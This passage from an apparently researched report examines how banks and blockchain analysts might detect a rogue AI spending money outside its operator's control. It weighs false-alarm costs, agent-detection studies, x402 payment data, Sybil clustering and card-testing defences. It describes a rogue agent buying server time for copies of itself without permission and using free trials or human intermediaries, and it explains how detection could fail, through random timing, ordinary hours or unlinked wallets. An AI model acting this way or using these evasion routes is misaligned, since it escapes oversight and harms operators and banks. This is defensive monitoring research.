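If an analyst spent half an hour on each of the 10,009 flags, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years for one person. That is about 560 hours for each rogue account found, in addition to the time banks already spend reviewing alerts for ordinary crime.

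Some would reply that a missed rogue AI could be catastrophic, so even thousands of false alarms are worth checking. Suppose a check costs c, the flagged account has a probability p of being rogue, and stopping a rogue account prevents an average loss of L. If q is the probability that checking a rogue account leads someone to stop it in time, the check is worth its cost when:

p × q × L > c, or p > c/(qL)

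At $60 an hour, the half-hour check costs $30. If it always worked (q = 1), a precision of 0.09% would justify it whenever the average loss was above about $33,000. On these assumptions the reply is right, and 10,000 false alarms are no reason to give up. If the loss were $1 billion, a 3 in 100 million chance that an account was rogue would be enough to justify checking it. But even an account that the system had screened and not flagged would have about a 1 in a million chance of being rogue, more than 30 times that threshold. A large enough loss can justify checking every account, so it gives little guidance on which ones to check.

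The assumption that a check always works is also too optimistic. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, and an AI that does freelance programming has one. If analysts recognised 1 rogue account in 100 and someone stopped 1 in 10 of those in time, q would be 0.001 and the loss would have to exceed $33 million. False alarms can hurt customers too. If the bank froze one flagged account in ten and each freeze cost an innocent customer $1,000, the average cost of a flag would rise to about $130 and the required loss to about $145 million.

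A catastrophe could easily cost more than that, but L is an average over all rogue accounts, and most of them might do little damage. If 1 in 10,000 rogue accounts would cause a trillion dollars of harm and the rest none, L would be $100 million and the checks would no longer be worthwhile. So the strength of the high-stakes reply depends less on the number of false alarms than on whether a check can recognise a rogue AI and how often a rogue AI would do serious harm.

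Analysts' time is also limited, so c should include the value of whatever else they could have done with the half-hour. Jonas and Harper argued that following false leads would take investigators away from real ones. *SuperFreakonomics* claims that this happened after 2001, when money and staff moved from financial crime to terrorism, and suggests that the shift may have contributed to the financial crisis. The link to the crisis is speculative, but the staff who moved were unavailable for other work. The National Research Council insisted that a programme should meet a higher standard than being "better than doing nothing".

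A bank's analysts might instead review flagged accounts linked to a known rogue wallet. At the precisions worked out above, 65% of these accounts involve a rogue AI, compared with 0.09% of flags from general screening, so half an hour spent on a linked account is about 700 times as likely to concern a rogue AI. Analysts should check the linked accounts first, even if a missed case could be catastrophic.

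## Tests of whether an AI-run account can be told from a human one

Researchers can recognise some AI agents on a website with very few errors. A bank looking for a rogue AI would also have to distinguish it from the other agents using its accounts, most of which would be doing what their operators wanted.

### Three separate questions

A bank could ask whether an account is automated, whether an AI model is making the decisions, or whether that AI is outside its operator's control. These are separate questions, and their answers can differ for the same account.

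| Who or what makes the payments | Automated? | AI model deciding? | AI outside its operator's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll software that pays staff on fixed dates | Yes | No | No |
| A person who follows a chatbot's advice on what to buy | No | Largely | No |
| A company's purchasing agent, buying server time as instructed | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same agent, buying server time for copies of itself without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
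| A freelancer who makes payments for a rogue AI | No | Yes | Yes |

The purchasing agent runs the same model and software whether or not it has permission, so a test that recognises the software would give the same result before and after the agent went rogue.

Recognising agents would still narrow the search. Suppose a bank has 50 million accounts, agents run a million of them, and ten of those agents are rogue. A perfect agent detector would rule out the 49 million accounts that people run, so rogue agents would run 1 in 100,000 of the remaining accounts, up from 1 in 5 million. The bank would need another test to find the ten among the million. The detector would also miss any rogue AI that paid through a person.

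### Recognising agents on websites

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran seven browser agents (AI agents that operate a web browser) 1,000 times each and recorded 546 sessions by 56 students. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell whether a session came from a person or an agent, and which agent it was.

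The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

One classifier that used only typing, scrolling and pointer movement scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for six agents, run 30 times each, and 30 people. Behaviour on the page was enough to identify every session correctly.

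When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding data about the browser kept the score above 0.93. Some of the errors may have come from mistaking one agent for another, which would matter less to a bank than mistaking an agent for a person. But a bank's payment page would be another unfamiliar task, and a rogue AI might well run on software that was missing from the classifier's training data.

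*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website could identify which AI model was making an agent's decisions. The researchers gave 14 models the same 1,050 question-answering and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. From the agents' clicks, scrolls and timing, a classifier identified individual models with F1 scores from 0.45 to 0.96. When the researchers changed the software that connected the models to the browser, the classifier did little better than guessing. Training it on both kinds of software brought the overall score back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

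The classifier was much weaker at detecting models it hadn't been trained on. The researchers measured how often it rated a session by an unknown model as less familiar than a session by a known one, where guessing would give 50%. The score was above 60% for most models and reached 84% for the best, but it was only 38% for one model on one set of tasks. The experiment included no people, so it doesn't show whether the method can tell people from agents. Even correctly identifying the model would give little evidence of whether an agent is under control, because the same model may run thousands of honest agents and one rogue one.

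None of the three teams used bank records or included an agent outside its operator's control. Banks may have run their own tests without publishing the results.

### Timing and amounts

People sleep, so an account that makes payments at every hour of the day may belong to software. But subscription billing, trading programs and shopping agents waiting for a price to fall also run all night. The website experiments couldn't test whether payment times reveal an AI-run account, because most agents in Wang and colleagues' study finished a task within three minutes. A proper test would need weeks of records from accounts whose controllers the researchers already knew. Public blockchains provide some of those records.

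Experts disagree somewhat about how useful an account's hours of activity would be as a test. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a June study for the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, draws on interviews with 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems outside human control. Its chapter on behaviour relies on three of them, two from cybersecurity and one from AI safety, who all doubted that timing was reliable. One expected a rogue AI to keep human hours, and another thought that an agent with no deadline might work at an ordinary pace anyway. Round-the-clock activity still came up as a useful anomaly in interviews for a different chapter. Checking for it might catch a careless system, but a bank couldn't treat ordinary hours as evidence that a person was in charge.

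The speed and regularity of actions are easier to test. Kang and colleagues' classifier identified 86% of sessions correctly using only the timing of requests to the website. That figure includes conventional web crawlers, which were easy to recognise, and the F1 score for people was only 0.54. Timing also differed between agents. Claude's requests were fast and steady, Gemini's were slow and steady, and ChatGPT's came in bursts with long pauses between them.

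A bank would have less data, since one visit to a website can produce dozens of requests but perhaps only one payment. The F1 score from timing was only about 0.3 after the first few requests. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random pauses also made their classifier much less accurate. Retraining largely restored its accuracy, partly because the classifier could rely more on what the agents clicked, which payment records don't show. Regular timing is also normal for accounting software and for any agent that restocks supplies on a schedule.

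Payment amounts seem less promising. A monitor could look for identical sums, very small sums or spending that rises in step with income, but none of the website experiments used amounts to recognise agents. A rogue AI renting a server would pay the advertised price, like any other customer. Legitimate agents that buy data a few cents at a time would produce long runs of tiny payments. Fraud-scoring systems do use amounts, but they can be trained on confirmed cases of fraud.

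### Devices, typing and pointer movement

A website can record a visitor's browser, screen size, fonts and type of computer. Wang and colleagues' classifier scored 0.82 using only this information. Three of the agents sometimes had identical traces because they ran on the same computer. No agent shared a trace with a student, but the students used their own machines. If a customer runs an agent on their own laptop, the bank may see the same laptop it has seen for years.

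Kang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because all 30 of their human participants used one laptop belonging to the researchers. A classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop instead of the people. When the team removed the features most likely to identify a machine or network, the F1 score for identifying people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 using data about the encrypted connection, but stayed perfect using behaviour on the page.

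Commercial tools may be less effective than the methods in these experiments. Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot-blocking tools of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and only one of the seven agents failed to complete the tasks. That agent, Manus, is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the tools may have blocked it because it identified itself. The test didn't cover the better tools that a bank might well pay for.

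In Wang and colleagues' experiment, typing and pointer movement distinguished the agents from the students most clearly. Three agents pasted their text, and a fourth normally filled in a field without pressing any keys. The other three typed with average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far shorter than the students' gaps. The students' pointers moved continuously across the page, while the agents' jumped straight to whatever they were about to click.

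These habits may not last. Kang and colleagues recorded pointer movement between clicks from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, so whether the pointer jumps from click to click seems to depend on the agent's version or set-up. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for researchers running online studies, says that typing and pointer data are hard for current agents to fake consistently, but that newer models already vary their mouse movements. It also recommends recording when participants switch windows, which may reveal a person consulting an AI.

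Legitimate customers also leave some of these traces. Password managers fill in fields without typing, and some disabled people control a computer without a mouse. A bank gets this data only when the customer uses the bank's website or app. If an agent types a card number into an online shop, the shop may record the typing, but the bank sees only a card payment. If a program sends payment instructions directly to the bank's computers, there is no typing or pointer movement to record.

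### Merchants, declined payments and identity checks

AI models might also have recognisable preferences. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what shopping agents choose and why. They randomly varied what the agents saw so that they could trace differences in the agents' choices to particular changes in the shop. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also uses consumer-choice experiments.

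A bank would struggle to use this kind of result, because it sees which shop received the money but not which other products were on the page. If a model tended to choose the first product in a list, the habit would be obvious to the shop, but the bank would see an ordinary purchase. The bank can more easily see the type of merchant, but heavy spending on computing would not distinguish a rogue AI from a legitimate research agent.

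An account's response to an obstacle might reveal more about who runs it than a routine purchase would. After a declined payment, a person might ring the bank or give up, whereas an agent might retry immediately or look for another way to finish its task. None of the website experiments included a declined payment or an identity check. Kang and colleagues did include a page that responded slowly to a click, but four of the six agents skipped it in every run. The researchers suspect the agents skipped the page because it came last in their plans, so the result is weak evidence of how agents react to delay.

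When Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of credits in METR's tests, it found a free model to use. This hints at one way to recognize an AI-run account, though a legitimate agent might do the same. An agent may never face an identity check if a real person has already passed it.

A declined payment gives the bank a reason to call the operator, but the operator's answer may be wrong. Interviewees in Bollinger and colleagues' study warned that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful, and lose track of what it has done. An operator who approves every request would also approve requests from a rogue agent. A bank could test this by asking consenting customers about a mix of real and invented purchases and counting how many invented ones they approve.

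### Excessive thoroughness and misplaced skill

The three experts on behaviour preferred to look at what an AI system produced. They thought the most useful warning signs were excessive thoroughness and a mismatch between skill and goal. For example, a human attacker who wants to disguise some code might alter one function and rename a few variables, while an AI might disguise the entire program. An example of a mismatch would be an attack as sophisticated as a government's on a target that hardly seemed worth the effort.

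These examples come from cyberattacks, and Bollinger and colleagues did not test them on payments. Excessive thoroughness might sometimes show in an account. Suppose the design company's agent needs one photograph and buys licences for four hundred. The operator could see the excess on the receipt, but the bank would see only a larger payment to a photo library. If the agent instead bought a dozen overlapping subscriptions, the bank would see the separate payments but wouldn't know the task needed only one. A legitimate agent with vague instructions could make either mistake.

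Misplaced skill is even harder to see in a payment record, which shows neither the skill nor the goal directly. The nearest equivalent may be a small business that spends far more on computing than its trade seems to require, but many start-ups do the same. In the stolen-money case, investigators could judge the thief's skill from how the thief broke in, but that evidence would be on the victim's computers rather than in the bank's records.

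One interviewee suggested that a rogue AI might also stand out for what it didn't buy. Human attackers often get passwords and tools from other criminals, whereas an AI might do all the work itself. But the lack of such purchases would make its account look more like an ordinary customer's.

Other interviewees were more sceptical of the whole approach. A security engineer described years of attempts to flag unusual computer activity automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". A software engineer thought it futile to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces, and recommended watching for harmful activity whoever was behind it. Banks largely do this already, but it would not help in cases where an AI earns its money.

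### Rare events in live accounts

Laboratory experiments usually contain a higher share of agents than a bank would, so a larger share of a classifier's flags are correct. Suppose a classifier recognises every agent but mistakes 1% of people for agents. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it would wrongly flag about 5 human sessions and correctly flag 7,000 agent sessions, so 99.9% of its flags would be right. At the bank with 50 million accounts, it would wrongly flag 490,000 people and correctly flag the million agents, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

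Small experiments also can't rule out errors of this size. Kang and colleagues' classifier misclassified none of the 30 people, but a classifier with a true error rate of nearly 10% would do equally well about one time in twenty. The million-account example required a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a test was that accurate, researchers would have to run it on about 330,000 legitimate accounts without a single false flag. Those accounts would have to be run by legitimate agents, because the bank is trying to distinguish those agents from rogue ones.

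Interviews can't supply the missing error rates. Experts can suggest signs that nobody has thought to measure, but the people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had no confirmed rogue AI attack to learn from. One said he was not fully equipped to judge the question empirically. Agreement among three people may also reflect a shared background in studying human attackers.

A bank could already measure how often a test flags legitimate agents by running it on accounts whose operators confirm what their agents bought. Measuring how often the test catches rogue agents is harder. Bollinger and colleagues propose exercises with autonomous agents in controlled environments, and a bank could adapt the idea by instructing agents to misuse test accounts. But those agents would do so only in ways the designers had imagined, so the exercise would probably overstate the chance of catching a real rogue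 AI.

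## Measurements of agent payments and bot wallets on public blockchains

Public blockchains hold the payment records of hundreds of thousands of wallets, many of which supposedly belong to AI agents. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much agents buy and to find wallets that share an owner. None of the wallets is known to belong to a rogue AI, but the studies show which warning signs still work when legitimate customers are also software.

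### How an x402 payment works

Most of the data on agent payments comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource with a stablecoin. Suppose the design company's agent wants a stock photograph that costs one cent. It requests the file from the seller's server, which replies with the standard web code 402, "Payment Required", the price and a payment address. The agent uses its wallet's private key to sign an authorisation for one cent of USDC, a US-dollar stablecoin. A facilitator, a company that processes these payments, submits the signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. Once the payment settles, the seller sends the photograph.

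For an x402 payment, the blockchain records the amount, the time and the addresses of the payer, the seller and the facilitator. The request and the purchased content travel over the ordinary web, so the blockchain doesn't show what was bought or whether the buyer was an agent. It also doesn't label the payment as x402, and the signed authorisation can't identify it because other programs use the same kind.

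### The size of agent commerce

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted x402 payments on Base, a low-fee public blockchain, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They included a USDC transfer if it used a signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 payments from 491,587 payer addresses, worth about $44.1 million in total, or 32 cents each on average. A rougher count on Solana, another blockchain, added 49 million payments worth $9 million.

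The total depends heavily on the counting rule. If the researchers had counted every signed authorisation, regardless of who submitted it, the value on Base would have been $772 million.

The number of payments is easy to inflate, though people in the industry cite it as evidence that an agent economy has arrived. Services rank higher in public lists when they process more payments, and the facilitator pays the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled only about $356,000. They therefore sorted the payments by where the money went.

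| Category | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or money circulates within a cluster of linked wallets and none of it leaves | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | The payer and recipient are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

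Three wallets made over 90% of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of the $416,000 it received back to the wallet that had funded the others.

Excluding the fictitious payments, at most $20.3 million could be real commerce. The lower bound is $187,861, the amount of unattributed money that demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. If an agent costs a dollar an hour to run, the lower bound would pay for 28 agents for all 280 days, and the upper bound for about 3,000.

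A large rogue population could stand out in such a small market. A thousand copies spending $24,000 a day through x402 would equal a third of the upper bound on average daily spending. But a sudden rise would be weak evidence of rogue activity, since a single operator's campaign once added nearly two million payments a day. The copies could also rent servers without using x402.

The market is small on the sellers' side too. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 resources on Base, but they used only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 97 had received $100 or more. An AI that earned just enough to cover running costs of a dollar an hour would take in $168 in a week, placing it among the roughly one hundred highest-earning sellers. An analyst could investigate that many by hand, but this would become harder as the market grew and would miss an AI that sold its work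 without listing it.

### When honest customers are bots

Most existing methods for finding fake trades in crypto markets assume that honest traders behave like people. Ling and colleagues explain why several of these methods fail for agent payments.

Automation and regular timing are normal for honest agents and other business software. Even long runs of identical round payments, once a sign that a script was faking trades, may come from honest customers of a seller that charges a tenth of a cent per request.

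A shared funding source was one of the strongest signs that several wallets had the same owner. But companies that provide wallets for agents often fund all their customers' wallets from one treasury, so on the ledger a thousand customers look like a thousand wallets that one person set up to trade with each other.

Ling and colleagues argue that the only test that still works is whether value leaves the payer's cluster of wallets. They built a graph of the payments, the transfers that had funded the paying wallets, and the transfers recipients made to move the money elsewhere. They then grouped wallets that shared a funder, but only if that funder supplied almost nobody outside the group, so that the customers of a large exchange would not all count as one cluster. Finally, they checked whether each payment went to an address outside the payer's cluster.

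The test works because an honest wallet company has no reason to collect a seller's takings and return them to the treasury that funded the buyers. Someone faking sales does, because otherwise each fake sale would cost them money. The researchers measured how much a cluster exaggerates its trade with an inflation factor:

inflation factor = all payments by the cluster / payments that leave the cluster

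A factor of 1 means that every payment goes to an outsider, and the factor is infinite for a closed loop. One of the large clusters had a factor above 7,800.

The internal category is less certain than the fictitious one. A shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner, and a company might use internal payments to track real work for its customers. If the researchers treated the wallets in every cluster based only on shared funding as independent, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 84.98% to 72.38%. Most of the payments would still not be evidence of trade between independent parties.

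### A rogue AI that buys real services

A rogue AI that rented a server from a real company would pass this test, because its money would reach an outsider. In the earned-money case, its income would also come from outsiders. In the authorised-account case, the agent's payments for its own purchases would leave the cluster in the same way as payments for the purchases its operator wanted. The test is meant to find buyers who get nothing for their money, whereas a rogue AI would be buying computing power to use.

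The AI might fail the test if its copies mostly paid one another. But its payments would then be among millions made by people inflating their numbers, and an analyst would probably mistake the AI for one of those people.

The test also rules out few wallets. The unattributed category still contains 457,400 payers, or 93% of all payers in the census. Setting aside the fictitious and internal payments removes 85% of the payments but only 7% of the payers, because a few operators were responsible for most of the fake traffic.

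Ling and colleagues tried to sort the remaining payers by behaviour. Seven people read summaries of 500 payers' activity and judged whether each was a real customer, and the researchers trained classifiers on the 438 clear verdicts. A majority vote of three classifiers flagged 88% of the 457,400 payers as behaving like fakes. The researchers present this result only as an estimate, because nobody knew who controlled the 500 wallets. The classifiers therefore learned to imitate human opinions, which may rest on outdated ideas of what a bot looks like. Someone looking for a rogue AI would still have about 400,000 flagged wallets to search.

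Timing was somewhat more informative. The researchers measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, with 0 meaning a constant rate. Among payers with at least 50 payments, the median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services and 0.08 for fictitious payers. In a randomly chosen pair with one payer from each group, the customer would have the stronger daily rhythm about 85% of the time. This suggests that people prompted many of the real purchases, perhaps by giving their agents work during the day.

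But the comparison was between customers and fake traffic, with no rogue AI in either group. It also can't be applied to most wallets, since 73% of all payers were active on only one day.

### Finding one owner behind many wallets

If a rogue AI made copies of itself, it might control many wallets. Airdrop organisers have the most experience of finding groups of wallets with a single owner. In an airdrop, a crypto project gives tokens to its past users. Some users open hundreds of wallets to collect more than their share, so the organisers try to remove these Sybil accounts before distributing the tokens.

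Arbitrum, a network that extends the Ethereum blockchain, held an airdrop in March 2023. The Arbitrum Foundation explains that its analysts drew a graph of every transaction on the network, split it into groups and treated large, densely connected groups as probable Sybils, meaning sets of wallets controlled by one person. Each group then counted as one recipient. The blockchain security company Beosin (2023) describes a second graph that contained only the first transfer into each wallet and the last transfer out. These transfers help identify Sybils because someone who opens hundreds of wallets has to fund them and will usually want to collect the proceeds in one place.

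Screening for the Arbitrum airdrop left 625,143 eligible addresses, according to *An on-chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* by Nansen, a blockchain-analytics company that helped design the distribution. X-explore, another analytics company, later reported that 148,595 of these, nearly a quarter, were Sybil addresses. It also claimed that over 21% of the tokens went to at least 4,000 Sybil groups, according to crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks*. X-explore relied on its own model, so it may have misclassified some addresses.

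LayerZero, which connects different blockchains, tried to get Sybils to confess before its 2024 airdrop. Anyone who reported their own wallets within two weeks could keep 15% of their tokens. *Addressing Sybil Activity* says LayerZero would then publish a list of the Sybils it had identified and pay a bounty to people who reported others. ForkLog reports that owners confessed to about 100,000 addresses. These addresses are unusually good evidence because each owner had to sign a message proving control of the wallet. But the owners who confessed were probably the ones who most expected to be caught, so they may not be typical.

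Qureshi reports in *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* that the preliminary list had about 800,000 addresses, or 13% of the six million that had used LayerZero. LayerZero's chief executive said in a post reproduced by ForkLog that the company had received over 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours of opening the bounty programme. The number of appeals doesn't show how many flags were wrong, because a Sybil owner with a lot to lose has a strong reason to appeal, while an honest user who expects a few dollars may not bother.

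An organiser can reduce such mistakes by accepting that more Sybils will get through. Nansen says it made this choice for an airdrop on another network, Linea, where it cut the list from 1,297,203 addresses to 780,243.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the best available error rates in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, a peer-reviewed study mostly by staff of the crypto exchange Binance. They used data on 193,701 addresses from a Binance airdrop, including 23,240 that the exchange had labelled as Sybils. For each address, they collected the transactions up to two steps away in either direction. They trained a classifier on 75 features, including when the address first received money, when it joined the airdrop and how much it sent. The classifier had 94% precision and 92% sensitivity, compared with 80% and 82% for an existing commercial method.

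These figures depend on the quality of the labels. Binance's staff first picked out suspicious addresses by hand and by clustering, and took back their rewards. They then labelled an address as a Sybil if its owner lost an appeal or never made one, but some owners who didn't appeal may have been honest. The classifier may also have partly learned to reproduce the original clustering, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

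Even if the labels were perfect, the classifier's precision would be far lower in a search for rogue AIs. About 12% of the addresses in the study were Sybils. If the test data had the same mix, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.76% of the legitimate addresses. If it had the same error rates on a million accounts, ten of them rogue, it would correctly flag 9 accounts and wrongly flag about 7,600, a precision of 0.12%.

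The airdrop also made the Sybils easier to find. Their owners were all working toward the same reward and deadline, so they tended to open wallets shortly beforehand, do the minimum to qualify and then abandon them. Copies of a rogue AI would have no such deadline. If each copy earned and kept its own money, there might also be no common funder or final transfer to a shared wallet to link the copies.

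### Trading bots and registered agents

Programs traded on blockchains long before AI agents did, and researchers built classifiers to detect these bots. Ling and colleagues cite *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, by Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), as an example of detecting bots from their behaviour, including regular timing. In a market of agents, knowing that a wallet belongs to a bot would barely narrow the search for a rogue AI.

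Later research has started from wallets whose owners say they belong to AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a public system in which anyone can register an agent and review other people's. It found 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one declared service, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of the number of working agents.

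Linking a registered agent to its payments is also hard because several agents can share a wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases and found that the median agent on Base had received $0.70 through x402.

The reviews are probably not a reliable way for a monitor to recognise honest agents. Xiong and colleagues flagged 91% of the reviewers on Base as probable Sybils because they traced back to the same first funders. Honest customers of one wallet company could also share a funder, so the true figure may be lower. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and reused the same tags across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Without the flagged reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no reviews. A rogue AI could have a good reputation on such a system, or could avoid registering.

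### Growth in the ability to pay

The number of agents that could make payments is probably growing much faster than these markets. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents. The tools came from 19,388 MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to external systems such as a calendar, a database or a wallet. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

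That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of published tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have spread about as fast as agent tools in general. An AI model decided which servers could make payments, and human checkers agreed with it 83% of the time, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Counts of published tools also do not measure payments. The number of addresses paying through x402 on Base fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while developers were still publishing new tools. However, Stein's count leaves out private tools, and an agent that can operate a web browser may be able to pay in an ordinary online shop without a special payment tool. Browser tools and other tools for open-ended settings made up a growing share of downloads. If that continues, counts of payment tools will become less and less informative about how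 many agents can spend money.

### What a ledger records and what it leaves out

Because the ledger is public, Ling and colleagues could test nine months of payments without asking a bank or a court for access, and other researchers could repeat the work with a different rule. If a cloud company discovered a rogue AI's wallet, an analyst could look up every transfer into or out of it, including the one that first funded it. The analyst could also check whether a proposed warning sign would have flagged the wallet earlier, which outsiders can rarely do with bank records.

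A complete list of transfers doesn't show who controls the wallets. Ling and colleagues could name some operators only because those operators had advertised their payment addresses under their own web domains. The three wallets that stopped within two seconds almost certainly had the same controller, but the ledger can't show who it was. LayerZero could prove that one owner controlled several wallets when the owner agreed to sign for each, and a rogue AI would have no reason to cooperate.

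The ledger also doesn't show the purpose of a payment. The seller knows what the agent requested, and the facilitator handles the payment before it reaches the ledger. Coinbase was the facilitator for 64% of the x402 payments on Base, so it could have watched most of them as they happened, though without knowing what each agent was supposed to buy.

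## The detection record against card-testing bots and fake-account networks

Payment firms have years of experience with automated crime. The best documented kinds are card testing, in which programs try stolen card numbers to see which ones work, and account farming, in which one party opens accounts in bulk to sell or exploit them. Firms that fight these crimes publish figures on their success, but many of these firms also sell the defences.

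### Card testing

A criminal who buys a list of stolen cards doesn't know which ones still work, so they run a program that makes a tiny purchase with each card or saves it as a payment method on a shop's website. The criminal can then sell the working cards or use them for larger purchases. The shop pays a network fee on every attempt, and Stripe, which processes online payments, says a small shop can go bankrupt within hours.

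Stripe blocked more than 20 million card-testing attempts a day at the peak of a wave in 2022. Its simplest defence, rate limits, caps the number of requests its system will process in a short period. Rate limits alone stopped nearly 40 million card tests that year. Stripe also says its fraud software, Radar, halved the number of successful attacks and did not block a larger share of honest payments.

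Rate limits work less well when an attack is spread across many merchants. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes card-testing campaigns that do this and stay below the limit at each merchant. A card network can still add up the attempts across merchants, which no single merchant can do.

Models trained on past payments can weigh many weak signs together. In 2025 Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe said that its earlier models had cut card testing by 80% over two years, and that the new one raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% almost immediately. Depending on the starting rate, a 64% increase could mean a rise from 10% to only 16%, or from 60% to 98%. The claim comes from a product announcement and covers only large businesses.

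According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), which also relies on the company's own figures, Visa blocked 13% more "enumeration" attacks, its term for this kind of mass testing, in the second half of 2025, while losses from them fell 16% compared with a year earlier. The fall in losses is better evidence that the defences work, because Visa could have blocked more attacks only because there were more. But losses can lag behind attacks. When Visa examined card data from two criminal marketplaces, it traced 85–93% of the accounts to enumeration at least 12 months earlier. Some of the losses in late 2025 may therefore reflect how well the defences worked in 2024.

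The delay can also help defenders, because a bank that learns of a successful test may have months to replace the card before anyone uses it for a large purchase. A rogue AI that stole cards this way would give the same early sign as a human thief, so the sign alone would not identify an AI.

### Farmed accounts

Someone who opens forty accounts under forty names may still use the same phone or internet connection for all of them. Firms therefore look for devices, internet addresses and email domains that several accounts share, especially those already seen in a case of abuse. More than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network are linked to a single person opening several accounts, according to *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, a May 2026 post by Stripe product manager Bakouch.

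Many of these people want computing power. Lin and Wang, who work on Stripe Radar, report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. In two months Stripe blocked 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies, which it estimated saved them $4.4 million, or $8 a trial. Lin and Wang put the product's accuracy at 90%. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because if one in six trials were abusive, a program that approved every trial would be right 83% of the time.

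A rogue AI could also get some of its computing power from free trials. Its bank would have no payments to screen for these, but the companies offering them might notice that the accounts were linked.

PayPal found a similar problem after it began offering new customers $5 or $10 to join. In February 2022 it disclosed that it believed 4.5 million of its 426 million accounts were illegitimate (The Paypers, *PayPal identifies 4.5 million illegitimate accounts*, 2022). Its risk team had found bot farms creating many of them, according to Digital Commerce 360. PayPal also abandoned its target of 750 million active accounts (Finextra, *PayPal reveals 4.5 million accounts were ‘illegitimate’, shares plummet*). The number is probably more trustworthy than one in an advertisement because disclosing it was embarrassing, but it includes only the accounts that PayPal had found.

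Fake accounts are far more common than rogue AIs are likely to be, so a test for them would raise a much smaller share of false alarms. PayPal's 4.5 million fake accounts were about 1% of its total. If a test caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other accounts, about 49% of the accounts it flagged would be fake. At a company where one in six sign-ups was fake, that share would be about 95%. In the earlier example of ten rogue accounts in a million, only 0.09% of the accounts flagged by the same test would be rogue.

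### Storm-1152

A group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152 ran the largest fake-account farm in the public record. It created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. It also sold ways to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes how the investigation developed. In February 2023 a security researcher noticed that more and more Outlook accounts were sending mass phishing emails and wondered whether the accounts were connected. Another team had seen a growing number of bots attempting the CAPTCHAs on Microsoft's sign-up page. In March, so many fake accounts signed up for free trials at one of Microsoft's large customers that they caused outages, and the customer blocked all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses. Other partners complained too. Microsoft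 then worked with Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against bots, to find and disable the group's accounts.

In December 2023 Microsoft obtained a court order and seized the group's US-based websites. Sign-up traffic fell by about 60%. Microsoft's algorithms and partners had separately identified about 60% of sign-ups as abusive, so the drop is unusually good evidence that its detection worked. If most of the flagged sign-ups had been honest, closing the websites would not have made them disappear. The comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining sign-ups came from other farms that Microsoft had missed.

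The group later returned with a new website, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit the following July to take control of it.

### Money mules in Hong Kong

Money mules let other people's money, often the proceeds of fraud, pass through their accounts. A person who lets a rogue AI use their account would be in a similar position, so methods for finding mules might help in the earned-money case.

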